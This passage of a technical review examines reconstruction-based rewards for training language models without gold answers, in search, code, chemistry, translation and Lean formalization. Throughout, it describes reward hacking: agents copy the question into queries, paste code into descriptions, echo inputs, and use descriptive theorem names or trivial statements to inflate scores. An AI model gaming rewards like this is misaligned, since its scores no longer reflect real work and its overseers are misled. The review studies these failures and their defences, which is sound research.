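| Question pasted into a query | Entity masking; showing only the results; overlap penalty; subtracting what the queries reveal | Good queries also share words with the question |
| Question restated in the final response | Deleting the response | A wrong answer doesn't lower the reward |
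| Dates and ordinary words left after masking | Wider masking; showing only the results | The reader may not know what the agent was looking for |
| Question reworded or shortened | Subtracting what the queries reveal; showing only the results | Good queries can reveal the question too |
| Names repeated in the search results | Instruction to reply "N/A" without evidence; filtering out pages that repeat the question | Depends on the reconstructor's judgement or the quality of the filter |
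| Hidden code in the choice of words | Frozen reconstructor; paraphrasing; added randomness | Codes based on meaning can survive |

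## What the search-agent experiments found

An and colleagues tested whether masking a search agent's queries leads to better answers. They trained the same three Qwen models with several different rewards and compared the agents on questions with known answers. On average, agents trained with the masked reconstruction reward did better than those trained with any other reward that doesn't use gold answers, and about as well as those trained on gold answers. But some of these leads depend on a single test set, and none of the experiments measured copying directly.

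### Test sets and rival rewards

The agents were trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested on seven datasets. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA contain general questions that one good search can often answer. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle contain multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one place, as the question about the birthplace of the Burj Khalifa's architect does.

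Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each response with the known answer and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted. It ignored differences in wording and accepted hedged responses if they included the whole correct answer and didn't contradict it. Each score below is the share of responses it marked correct.

Both training sets come with answers, most of them short, but the reconstruction reward does not use them. Questions in a field without answer keys may not have short, known answers, so the experiments only approximate the conditions the method is meant for.

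Search-R1, the method of Jin and colleagues, rewards only exact matches with the gold answer. A correct answer worded differently therefore gets no reward, even though Gemini would have accepted it in the final test.

Majority voting, or TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), treats the most common answer among several attempts as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. An and colleagues trained the TTRL agents on the questions from each test set, without the answers. This let the agents practise on the test questions before Gemini graded their answers, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

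RLIF (reinforcement learning from internal feedback) rewards a model for confidence, regardless of whether its answer is right. An and colleagues measured confidence by how far the model's next-word probabilities in the final response were from an even spread over all possible words.

The last competing method, the Constitutional Judge, is a language model that scores each attempt against a written rubric. The rubric covers the quality of the response, the progress from one query to the next, and how the agent uses the evidence it finds. Unlike the reconstructor, the judge uses the final response.

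Each of the three label-free alternatives has a known weakness. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, warn that majority voting and confidence rewards can reinforce a model's errors, because the signal comes entirely from the model's own outputs. They propose scoring responses with a separate model instead. A judge is a separate model, but *JURY-RL* (2026) notes that a judge's scores depend on the wording of its prompt, and that training can pass the judge's biases on to the agent.

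An and colleagues also tested the models without further training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches once with the user's question and gives the results to the model. Search-o1 instead prompts the model to search as it reasons.

| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one search (RAG) | 0.465 | 0.461 | 0.519 |
| None, repeated searches (Search-o1) | 0.486 | 0.364 | 0.607 |
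| Gold answers (Search-R1) | 0.601 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| Majority voting (TTRL) | 0.544 | 0.543 | 0.583 |
| Model confidence (RLIF) | 0.526 | 0.574 | 0.582 |
| Rubric judge | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.624 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.606 | 0.636 | 0.662 |

The rubric judge is the best label-free alternative to the reconstruction reward for all three models. An and colleagues report relative improvements over the rubric judge of 4.5%, 9.8% and 6.1%, which correspond to leads of 2.6, 5.7 and 3.8 percentage points. Compared with Search-R1, the reconstruction reward is 0.5 points ahead on the 7B model, 1.3 behind on the 4B model and 1.3 ahead on the 32B model.

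On the 32B model, reinforcement learning with either majority voting or confidence as the reward produced worse agents than prompting alone. Models fine-tuned to write out the gold answers did much worse than any of the search agents, with averages of 0.295, 0.247 and 0.354.

### How much the leads depend on one test set

The 32B average gives a misleading picture of the contest with the rubric judge.

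| Test set | Rubric judge, 32B | Masked reconstruction, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| TriviaQA | 0.556 | 0.896 |
| PopQA | 0.645 | 0.624 |
| HotpotQA | 0.665 | 0.666 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.739 | 0.718 |
| MuSiQue | 0.301 | 0.284 |
| Bamboogle | 0.731 | 0.712 |
| Average | 0.624 | 0.662 |
| Average without TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.623 |

The judge leads on four sets, ties on one and trails by 0.001 on another. It loses overall because of TriviaQA, where its score is 34 points lower. It would have had the higher average if it had scored above 0.819 there. The low score is hard to explain, because the same model scored 0.881 on TriviaQA without any training, and the smaller models scored 0.865 and 0.893 after training with the judge. Something may have gone wrong in one training run or in the grading, but An and colleagues don't discuss the result.

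The reconstruction reward appears clearly better than the judge on the two smaller models, but the result on the large model is uncertain. On the 7B model, reconstruction leads on all seven datasets, with its largest advantages on Bamboogle (0.608 against 0.544) and HotpotQA (0.598 against 0.545). On the 4B model, it also leads on every dataset and is more than 11 points ahead on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

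The majority-voting entry for the 4B agent on MuSiQue also looks odd. It is 0.018, compared with 0.173 for the 7B agent and 0.238 for the 32B agent. If the figure should have been 0.180, the 4B average would rise from 0.543 to 0.566, still the lowest of the trained search agents.

The half-point lead over Search-R1 on the 7B model depends on Bamboogle. Without it, the averages are 0.606 for reconstruction and 0.607 for Search-R1. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and the reconstruction agent scored 0.608 to Search-R1's 0.568, a difference of five questions. An agent whose true accuracy is 60% would often score anywhere between 56% and 64% on a sample this small.

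On the four multi-hop sets, Search-R1 has a higher average than the reconstruction reward for all three models, by 0.1, 1.7 and 0.6 points. With the 7B and 32B models, the reconstruction reward makes up the difference on general questions. We might have expected the opposite, since multi-hop questions have more parts for a reconstructor to check. But the margins are small, and An and colleagues report a single score for each method and test set, without error bars or repeated training runs.

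Search-R1 may also be an unusually weak baseline at 32B, where it averages 0.649, the same as at 4B. The trained 32B agent scored lower than the same model did with prompting alone, falling from 0.722 to 0.681 on Natural Questions and from 0.608 to 0.578 on PopQA. Training with gold answers shouldn't make an agent worse at the kind of question it trained on, so the exact-match reward or the training settings may have been a poor fit for the larger model.

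Gemini's double role as reconstructor and grader is another weakness. All seven sets have gold answers, so An and colleagues could have reported exact-match scores alongside Gemini's grades with little extra work. Exact matching favors Search-R1, which trains agents to produce the expected wording. But if the reconstruction agents had ranked nearly as well under exact matching, it would be harder to attribute the result to a bias in Gemini's grading.

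The main finding, that a reward without gold answers can train a competitive search agent, still holds. The reconstruction agents beat the best prompting method in the table by 12.0 points on the 7B model, 17.5 on the 4B model and 5.5 on the 32B model. These gaps are much larger than those between reconstruction and Search-R1.

### What changed when the reconstructor saw less

An and colleagues tested the bottleneck by training the 7B model four times, varying what the reconstructor could read. The table breaks down their results by question type and includes the two untrained baselines.

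| What the reconstructor read | General questions | Multi-hop questions | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full queries, results and final response | 0.723 | 0.439 | 0.561 |
| Full queries and results | 0.710 | 0.422 | 0.545 |
| Results only | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.584 |
| Masked queries and results | 0.744 | 0.503 | 0.606 |
| No training (Search-o1) | 0.568 | 0.425 | 0.486 |
| No training (RAG) | 0.662 | 0.318 | 0.465 |

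The cleanest comparison is between full and masked queries, with the final response hidden in both. Masking the queries raised the average score by 6.1 points and improved the score on every test set. The gain was 3.4 points on general questions and 8.1 on multi-hop questions.

We would expect this pattern if masking discourages harmful copying. Pasting the question into the search box is often sensible when one search can answer it, but if the question has several parts, the pasted query may find a page about one part and miss the rest. A reward that favours pasting should therefore do more harm on multi-hop questions, and removing that incentive should help more there.

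The RAG baseline does nothing beyond pasting, so its scores give a rough idea of how well an agent can do by pasting alone. It scored 0.662 on general questions but only 0.318 on multi-hop ones. Its search system may differ from the one the agents used, so the comparison isn't exact.

Even the leaky rewards produced agents that beat Search-o1 overall, scoring 0.561 and 0.545 against 0.486. These gains are weak evidence that leakage is a minor problem, because with full queries and results, nearly all of the improvement came from two datasets. TriviaQA rose from 0.588 to 0.852 and PopQA from 0.462 to 0.598, while the multi-hop average slipped from 0.425 to 0.422.

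Pasting could account for much of the gains. RAG scored 0.805 on TriviaQA and 0.535 on PopQA, well above Search-o1 on both. If an untrained agent learned only to enter the user's question every time, it could make most of the same gains. Training may also have taught the agent to search more often instead of relying on memory, or to present its answers more clearly. The scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but they do show that an agent's average score can rise a lot without any improvement on questions that need several searches.

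When An and colleagues hid the final response but left the queries unmasked, the average fell from 0.561 to 0.545. No test set improved, and one was unchanged. This doesn't fit a simple account of leakage, in which hiding the response should have improved results by removing a leak.

One possible reason is that hiding the response did nothing to close the leak. If a query already contains the whole question, a second copy in the response gives the reconstructor no new information, so removing that copy doesn't change the incentive to copy. But hiding the response also removes the only part of the reward that depended on what the agent told the user. GRPO keeps adjusting the response anyway, so answers could get worse.

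Chance is also a plausible explanation for the drop. Almost half of the total comes from Bamboogle, where the difference is six questions. Without Bamboogle, the drop shrinks from 1.6 points to 1.0, and a drop that small could easily come from differences between training runs.

The experiments don't include a run with masked queries and a visible response, so we don't know whether hiding the response helps or hurts An and colleagues' final design. If a visible response leaks the question, it should do the most harm when masking has already stopped the queries from leaking it. But the run might score above 0.606 if seeing the response mainly keeps the agent's answers focused on the question.

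Masked queries beat results alone by 2.2 points overall, but more than half of that difference comes from Bamboogle, where masked queries scored 0.608 and results alone 0.520, a gap of 11 questions. Without Bamboogle, the difference is 1.1 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, results alone did better, 0.588 against 0.567. Seeing what the agent asked probably helps the reconstructor, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against showing it the full queries.

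An and colleagues plot the average number of searches during training but don't report how many queries copied the question before or after masking. That count would be the most direct evidence for their explanation. If they are right, agents trained with full queries should copy more often as training goes on, and agents trained with masked queries should copy less, at least on multi-hop questions. The accuracy scores are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with masked rewards being less noisy. The four training runs used only the 7B model, so the size of the effect on the other two models is unknown.

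### Open-ended research

An and colleagues also tested the 7B and 4B agents on ResearchRubrics, a set of requests for research reports in ten fields. Each request has detailed grading criteria for qualities such as factual support and clarity. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports. This comparison didn't include majority voting, which has no obvious equivalent for long reports because two of them rarely agree in full.

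The reconstruction agents had the highest overall score on both models. An and colleagues report the agents' lead over each rival as a percentage, which lets us compare the rivals with each other. The table sets the score of Search-o1, the untrained agent, to 100.

| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (Search-o1) | 100 | 100 |
| Gold answers (Search-R1) | 94 | 100 |
| Model confidence (RLIF) | 92 | 95 |
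| Rubric judge | 98 | 111 |
| Masked reconstruction | 108 | 120 |

Training on gold answers didn't help the agents write reports. The 7B agent got about 6% worse and the 4B agent stayed almost the same, even though both had improved greatly on short questions. Search-R1 rewards brief answers that match a string, and learning to produce them is of little use for writing a long report. The reconstruction reward doesn't favor any particular response length or style, so it may have left the model's ability to write reports intact.

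That would explain why the reconstruction agents did better than Search-R1, but not why they beat the untrained agents by 8% and 20%. The most likely reason is better searching. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the report, so any improvement must come from the evidence the agent gathers or from side effects of training.

An and colleagues don't describe any separate training for this test, so the agents had presumably trained only on short factual questions. The result is therefore encouraging evidence that search skills carry over to longer tasks. But we can't infer from it what would happen if an agent were trained with this reward on open-ended requests, which often contain no names to mask.

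The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also closely related to the reconstructor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If both tend to treat the same kinds of evidence as relevant, agents trained on Flash's reconstructions may have an advantage when Pro grades them.

### Newer ways to train without gold answers

As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of Cycle-Consistent Search. Several newer methods also train search agents without human-written answers, and their results provide context for An and colleagues' comparisons.

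Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, start from the same idea as majority voting but don't commit to a single winning answer. They group the agent's answers by meaning and give each group a weight, which is higher if the answer is common and if the search results support it. Each step of an attempt then earns a reward for making the group that contains the attempt's answer more probable, and this reward is multiplied by the group's weight.

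They used the same seven test sets but graded answers by exact matching instead of with a language model. Their method averaged 0.360 on a 4B model and 0.388 on an 8B model. GRPO with gold answers scored 0.371 and 0.388, and plain majority voting scored 0.344 and 0.374. Majority voting therefore trailed gold answers by only 2.7 and 1.4 points, compared with between 5.7 and 10.6 points in An and colleagues' experiments.

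The smaller gap is surprising because exact matching should favour agents that trained on the gold wording. Hu and colleagues used different models, trained on one shared set of questions rather than on each test set in turn as An and colleagues did, and counted answers with the same meaning as one vote. Any of these differences could have affected the gap. Majority voting may be a stronger rival than An and colleagues' results suggest, so the lead they report over it may not hold in other setups. Hu and colleagues didn't test the reconstruction reward, and their scores can't be compared with An and colleagues' because the two groups graded answers differently.

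Self-play removes the need for human-written questions as well. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles. As a proposer, the model explores a collection of documents and writes a question with a reference answer. As a solver, it gets only the question and searches for the answer. A frozen copy of the original model then checks the solver's answer against the reference. *π-Play* (2026) also trains search agents through self-play without outside data. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) keeps the chain of facts behind each question and gives the solver partial credit for reaching intermediate facts.

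Tan and colleagues raised average accuracy on six difficult search tests from 38.19% to 51.52% with a 9B model and from 51.25% to 62.54% with a 27B model. Generating good questions was the hard part. When the untrained 9B model wrote questions from a simple prompt, a judge model classified only 24.2% as needing several documents. Another 47.1% looked complicated but needed a single lookup, and the rest gave away the answer or lacked support. The share needing several documents rose to 78.6% after training with a prompt that made the proposer build an explicit chain of evidence before writing each question.

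The reconstruction reward uses real users' questions, which avoids the problem of badly written questions but introduces the problem of copying. A company with years of search logs might prefer it, but a company with only a collection of documents would have to use self-play.

The tests in *SearchMaster* are also much harder than An and colleagues' seven sets. One *SearchMaster* test, BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 questions that require extensive browsing through a fixed collection. Tan and colleagues list a 32B version of Search-R1 at 10.36% on it, the same score as the untrained Qwen3-32B, while their own 27B agent reached 72.29%. Matching Search-R1 on the older sets is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle difficult searches. An and colleagues also allowed at most four actions per question, compared with up to 200 in *SearchMaster*.

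Long searches also make a single reward for the whole attempt less useful, because a good attempt may contain many wasted steps. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving every step in an attempt the same advantage, as An and colleagues do. The 4B model's average accuracy fell from 0.360 to 0.351, and its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 0.367 to 0.287, although accuracy improved on three of the seven datasets.

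With gold answers, a trainer can judge individual steps in more detail. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work backwards from the answer and find the clues a good search should uncover. Another call to the model then scores each step, adding credit for finding a clue and subtracting it for wrongly dismissing one. The 4B agent trained this way answered 37.3% of BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the open web. The closest equivalent without gold answers is Ying and colleagues' method for screen-operating agents, which compares the user's instruction with the goal inferred after each step. A trainer could score a search agent similarly after each query, but early queries in a good search reveal only part of the question, so the trainer would have to reward progress instead of a complete match.

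Accuracy also doesn't measure whether an agent admits that it found nothing. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested a 7B Qwen model on questions whose supporting evidence the experimenters had deleted. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of them. After at most 100 steps of Search-R1 training, it declined only 3% to 14%, depending on the run. The exact-match reward is zero for both a wrong answer and declining to answer, so guessing never lowers the agent's reward and occasionally raises it.

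The reconstruction reward ignores the final response, so it neither encourages guessing nor rewards an agent for admitting that it found nothing. An and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, not how often each agent declined to answer or was wrong, although their grader marked unattempted questions separately.

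## Round-trip rewards in code, chemistry, translation and formal mathematics

A search agent can paste the user's question into the search box because almost any question is a valid query. Many other tasks require output in a different language from the input, so copied input is easier to spot. For example, a Wolof translation shouldn't be in English, and a compiler rejects ordinary prose. Researchers have built round-trip rewards or training losses for several such tasks.

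| Task | Forward step | Return step | What the reward or loss compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting code | Program to description | Description to program | Structure of the two programs |
| Planning a chemical synthesis | Product to starting chemicals | Starting chemicals to product | Likelihood of the original product |
| Translation | English to Wolof, for example | Wolof to English | Runs of characters in the two English texts |
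| Formalising mathematics | English statement to formal statement | Formal statement to English | Embeddings of the two English statements |
| Explaining a verification result | Formal record to English explanation | Explanation to formal record | Content of the two records |

Copying doesn't disappear in these tasks. It tends to move into parts of the output that hold free text, such as comments and names.

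### Code

*BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to describe programs and to rebuild them from the descriptions. For each program, the model writes eight descriptions and tries once to rebuild the program from each. Each rebuilt program gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the dependencies among its parts match those in the original. This score is the reward for rebuilding. The reward for describing is the same score multiplied by a validity factor, which is 1 if the description fits a set format, 0.5 if it contains extra text, and 0 if it is unusable.

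The easiest way for the model to cheat is to paste the program into its own description. The format allows any imports the program needs, the function signature, a description in words, and at least one example of an input and its output. A filter uses text patterns to find this structure and deletes anything after it. If the model writes a description and then continues with the function body, the filter removes the body before the rebuilding step and the validity factor drops to 0.5.

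Code pasted inside the description is harder to catch. Xu and colleagues check that description lines are present but don't mention testing whether those lines contain English or code. The table uses invented similarity scores to show how much this matters.

| What the model writes | Similarity | Validity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific description | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| A vague description | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
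| A vague description followed by the function's body | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| The function's body inside the description | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

Even honest descriptions can drift towards copying. In one example, a Ruby function logs a test user in to a website. Before training, the model's description included little more than that. After training, the model described how the function visits the login page, fills in the email and password, and clicks the button. A programmer would find this more useful, but it also follows the code almost line by line and quotes one of the code's internal names, `new_user_session_path`. The reward doesn't distinguish helpful detail from line-by-line copying.

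Results on independent coding tests suggest that the descriptions didn't consist mostly of pasted code. If they had, the model would have practiced copying when it rebuilt the code, which helps little on a test that doesn't supply the answer. But the 7B model improved from 81.7% to 83.5% on HumanEval and from 78.6% to 81.0% on MBPP, both sets of Python problems. The HumanEval gain is only three of 164 problems, but the 3B model also improved on both tests.

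The gains in Ruby were larger. The 7B model went from 3.1% to 13.0% and the 3B model from 0.0% to 10.6%. When Xu and colleagues trained the 3B model only on the rebuilding step, it reached just 1.9%, so learning to write better descriptions seems to matter. However, some of the improvement may come only from training on a format similar to the Ruby test's. The untrained 3B model solved 73.8% of HumanEval and 33.8% of the problems in Go, a less common language, but none in Ruby, so it may have failed because of the format.

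Xu and colleagues didn't count how often descriptions contained code. They also trained both steps together with shared weights, which could allow a hidden encoding to develop between them, as in CycleGAN.

A stricter comparison of the two programs wouldn't solve the copying problem. In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) work with Verilog, a language for designing circuits. One model describes a circuit and another rebuilds it from the description. Software then feeds both circuits the same random inputs, typically 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs each, and checks that the outputs agree. This test accepts a correct circuit however it is written. A circuit rebuilt from code pasted into the description would also pass, because it behaves exactly like the original.

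They avoid most of the danger by using the round trip to select training examples instead of as a reward. The describing model isn't trained on which of its descriptions passed, so training doesn't push it to copy more. They also prove that both steps must be accurate if the round trip always preserves a circuit's behaviour. The proof assumes that a model gives the same answer every time only when that answer is right. It doesn't rule out quotation, since a description that quotes the code is accurate.

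### Chemistry

Besides converting between molecules and descriptions, Kong and colleagues' models predict what a set of chemicals will produce (reaction prediction) and, in reverse, which chemicals could produce a given product (retrosynthesis). The models write molecules as lines of text in SMILES notation, in which ethanol is CCO.

Retrosynthesis is the most similar of these tasks to search, because its input and output use the same notation. A model asked how to make a product can return the product as its own starting chemical. The frozen reconstructor then has to predict what that chemical will turn into, and the product is an obvious guess.

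Kong and colleagues' main defence is their bonus for valid output. Suppose the lowest log-likelihood early in training is −4, which sets the bonus at 4. An echo that makes the product almost certain but fails the format check might earn −0.05, while a poor answer in the right format, with a log-likelihood of −3, earns −3 + 4 = 1. An answer in the wrong format can never score above zero, and one in the right format scores below zero only if its log-likelihood falls below that early minimum.

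For retrosynthesis, an output gets a bonus if chemistry software finds that it contains several distinct, valid chemicals. An output that only copies the product contains one chemical, so it gets no bonus. Kong and colleagues trained a model called ChemDFM with and without the bonus and compared the share of answers that exactly matched the recorded one.

| Task | With format bonus | Without |
|---|---|---|
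| Description to molecule | 0.553 | 0.550 |
| Reaction prediction | 0.601 | 0.597 |
| Retrosynthesis | 0.323 | 0.157 |

It's unclear how much the bonus improves accuracy in retrosynthesis, where Kong and colleagues saw most of the echoing. Reported accuracy doubles from 0.157 without the bonus to 0.323 with it, but the 0.323 matches their result for a model that had also trained on known answers. A model trained without known answers scored only 0.151 with the bonus. Kong and colleagues don't say whether the model that scored 0.157 had trained on known answers. If it hadn't, the bonus made almost no difference to accuracy.

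A model could presumably also get around the rule by returning the product along with an irrelevant second chemical, such as water. Kong and colleagues suggest penalising similarity between input and output, or adding a judge model, but leave both for future work.

Exact matching can also reject good answers. In one example, the recorded answer is a single ester, and the trained model names the same ester plus sodium hydroxide, a standard reagent for converting it into the product. A chemist would probably accept this answer, but it is marked wrong because it lists an extra chemical. The format rule may have encouraged the model to add the reagent, and the likelihood reward could have too, since the reagent makes the product easier to predict.

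Kong and colleagues argue that copying is mostly self-defeating when the input and output are in different notations. If a model returns a written description where a molecule should be, the reconstructor receives text that doesn't fit its prompt and should assign a low likelihood to the original. The small difference between 0.553 and 0.550 supports this. They don't report the same comparison for describing molecules in words, where cheating looks easier because a description could include the molecule's SMILES string and the reconstructor might copy it.

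### Consistency and accuracy in chemistry

Training improved the round trip much more than the task itself. The table gives exact-match scores for ChemDFM, trained without known answers.

| What the score measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction prediction and back | 0.547 | 0.821 |
| Reaction prediction alone | 0.559 | 0.601 |
| Retrosynthesis and back | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Retrosynthesis alone | 0.171 | 0.151 |

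The round trip starting with reaction prediction improved by 27 points, while reaction prediction itself improved by 4. The two figures come from different sets of reactions, so we can't calculate how much of the first gain carried over into the second. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the model partly learned to choose answers that its frozen copy could easily reverse, whether or not they were right. In retrosynthesis, exact matches became rarer even though the answers became more similar to the recorded ones by other measures. Extra reagents like the sodium hydroxide could explain this.

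The gains were larger for descriptions of molecules. BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and word pairs, rose from 0.286 to 0.447. In one case, the original model wrote only "The molecule is a triglyceride", which fits many molecules. After one round of training, the description also named the acid attached at all three positions, which narrows the structure to one.

The same description also called the molecule a metabolite of a particular bacterium, a claim that isn't in the reference description. A reconstruction reward does little to discourage such additions, because the extra claim doesn't make the structure harder to recover. After a second round of training, the description no longer mentioned the bacterium but still called the molecule a metabolite.

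Kong and colleagues also trained the model to be more confident in its answers, without any reconstruction. This raised BLEU-2 to 0.390, about two-thirds of the full improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from increased confidence, and the rest from checking that the model's descriptions can be reversed.

RTMol, the similar method that was slower to train, compares the original and reconstructed molecules by Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features they share divided by the number in either. This measure gives partial credit when the molecules are similar and ignores differences in notation, but it only works when the reconstruction is a molecule. In Kong and colleagues' comparison, the likelihood reward did slightly better on one such similarity measure, 0.781 against 0.757. Neither score penalizes copying, since a copied molecule would match perfectly.

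### Translation

A translation model can cheat a round-trip reward by leaving the text in English, since the return step then only has to repeat it to match the original perfectly. Attia and Fikri's reward does not prevent this, because it scores the English reconstruction by character overlap and does not score the intermediate translation. The 2016 dual-learning system also rewarded natural wording in the target language.

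They get most of their protection against copying from the model they start with, which comes from NLLB, a family of translation models trained on more than 200 languages. A marker sets the output language, so the model already tends to translate, and a KL penalty helps preserve this behaviour.

The choice of which step to train may also help. Attia and Fikri describe training on the return step, from the other language into English. If that is the step they train, the reward directly reinforces good reconstructions, not the translations that made them easy. Leaving a sentence in English would raise the score, but the update would mainly teach the model to repeat English when it sees English. The forward step would change only because both steps share the same weights. This weakens both the incentive to leave text untranslated and the incentive to preserve meaning when translating.

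The forward translations improved nonetheless. Attia and Fikri compared them with human translations into six languages using chrF++, a character-overlap score. The six-language average rose from 33.46 to 36.49 for the smaller model and from 35.47 to 38.18 for the larger one. (The paper gives the smaller model's starting average as 34.91, which doesn't match its own rows.) Dyula, a West African language, had one of the largest gains, from 18.03 to 22.50 for the smaller model. Untranslated English would score poorly against a Dyula reference, so widespread copying is unlikely.

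However, a standard method without reinforcement learning did about as well, averaging 36.18 and 38.38. It translates real text in the target language into English, then trains the model to recover the original from that translation. It needs text in the target language, while Attia and Fikri's method needs only English sentences.

Attia and Fikri also measured fluency with separate language models, each trained on a single language. Average log-probability rose for five of the six languages; for Dyula, it rose from −17.53 to −16.43. It fell slightly for Bhojpuri, from −14.93 to −14.97. Leftover English should have lowered these figures. They list monitoring for copying among their precautions but don't report how often copying occurred.

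A model could also cheat more subtly by translating into the wrong language. NLLB probably translates French better than Wolof, so a French translation might be easier to turn back into English. In the paper's appendix, one set of examples labelled Central Aymara is actually in Friulian, a language of north-eastern Italy. This is probably a labelling mistake, because the examples around it are also Friulian. But a reward based only on the English reconstruction wouldn't distinguish the two languages. Language-identification software could reject both untranslated text and translations into the wrong language with little computation.

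### Formal mathematics

Lean 4 is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its compiler rejects a statement that breaks the rules of the language but doesn't check whether the statement means the same as the English statement it was translated from. A model can also write `sorry` where a proof should go, and the compiler will accept the statement without a proof.

In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, Shebzukhov (2026) trained a 2B model to turn English problems into Lean statements. A frozen model translates each statement back into English, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two English texts, with no compiler check. After the model was trained on paired examples, reinforcement learning raised its average similarity from 0.513 to 0.669 on 700 new problems, and from 0.422 to 0.561 on 660 problems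 from the Putnam competition.

Some of this improvement came from a trick with theorem names. A Lean theorem's name has no effect on its mathematical meaning. The table shows three examples from Shebzukhov, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Name before | Name after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prove` | `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k` | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| `Nat.choose_sum` | `sum_of_binomial_coefficients` | 0.311 | 0.923 |
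| `qwen` | `positive_integers_a_b_c_d` | 0.590 | 0.988 |

The mathematics doesn't change in any of the three cases. Shebzukhov presents the second as an example of noticeably better Lean, although only the name changed.

The names help the reconstructor by passing on words from the problem, much as a copied search query does. They also seem to prompt it to answer in English. In all three examples, the frozen reconstructor had responded to the original version by repeating the Lean code, so the low scores came from comparing English with code. The trained model exploited this quirk by giving the theorem a descriptive name, and the reconstructor then wrote a proper English sentence.

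The third example also shows that an attempt with a serious error can score highly. The problem is to prove that 1 − a/b − c/d is greater than 1/1983³ for positive integers a, b, c and d with a/b + c/d < 1. The model declared all four as natural numbers, and Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. Both fractions are less than 1, so they become 0, as does 1/1983³, and all that remains to prove is that 1 > 0. The reconstructor wrote the fractions in their usual form, and the attempt scored 0.988.

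Shebzukhov chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how much of the average gain came from names. Some formal statements did improve. For a problem about sequences, the trained model kept the condition n ≥ 2, which the earlier model had dropped. Shebzukhov also acknowledges what he calls reward hacking, where the reconstructor sometimes repeats the original problem word for word.

A larger model provides the clearest evidence that the score needs a compiler check. Shebzukhov trained a 9B model on paired examples, without reinforcement learning, and it averaged 0.585 and 0.548 on the two sets of problems, higher on both sets than the 2B model trained the same way. But in the printed examples, the 9B model wrote mathematical reasoning in English instead of Lean. On the four-integer problem, its English scored 0.738, while the smaller model's Lean statement scored 0.590.

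*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a compiler from the start. Its reward is 1 if a statement compiles and a language model judges that it means the same as the English problem, and 0 otherwise. The judge sees the original problem, so this isn't a reconstruction reward. But the same kind of copying is a problem here, and Huang and colleagues tested the effect of removing each check.

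| Checks used in training | Statements that compile | Statements the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% |
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% |

Without the compiler, the model learned to paste the English problem into its answer. The model trained without the judge wrote the same trivial theorem every time. One example is named `realPartConstantImpliesConstant`, but its entire statement is `False`. Shebzukhov's reconstructor might have recovered a plausible problem from the name alone, whereas the judge rejected every statement from this model.

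Software removes comments from each statement before the judge reads it. Otherwise, a model could put the original English problem in a comment above an unrelated theorem, and the statement would still compile. This is a realistic risk because the reference files for the Putnam problems include the English problem as a comment. Huang and colleagues also remove "metadata", but they don't say whether this covers theorem names.

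With both checks, the share of a 7B model's single attempts that passed both rose from 4.04% to 26.15% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, and from 2.4% to 9.6% on new problems from textbooks. Training used only 859 English problems, without their formal versions, but those 859 included the ProofNet problems.

Passing both checks doesn't guarantee a correct statement. In a review of 100 samples, people accepted 38.8% of the trained model's compiled statements, while a judge model accepted 50.4%. For an earlier system, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. Huang and colleagues take the similar gaps as a sign that training didn't teach the model to fool the judge. That seems reasonable for such a small sample, but the judge still accepts about 12 percentage points too many statements.

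One of their examples shows the kind of error that remains. In the problem, the imaginary part of a function is constant, but the model wrote that whenever two values of the function are equal, their imaginary parts are equal, which is true of every function.

### Comparing facts instead of wording

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) replaces text similarity with a comparison of facts. Verification software can prove that a system does or doesn't have some property and record the evidence in a certificate, which might, for example, list the steps by which a financial process reaches a particular state. One small network turns the certificate into an English explanation, and another rebuilds the certificate from the explanation.

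If F(C) is the set of facts in the original certificate and F(C′) the set in the rebuilt one, two scores compare them:

soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Suppose the original has five facts. If the rebuilt certificate has four of them and no others, soundness is 1 and completeness is 0.8. If it has the same four plus an invented one, both scores are 0.8. An invented fact always lowers soundness, though it might barely change an embedding.

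Here, copying is part of the design. The names of states have no English equivalents, and an explanation that changed them would be wrong. The first network therefore chooses each word w from a mixture of two distributions:

P(w) = g × P_vocabulary(w) + (1 − g) × P_copy(w)

The network sets g at each step. When g is near 1, it writes an ordinary English word, and when g is near 0, it copies a name from the certificate.

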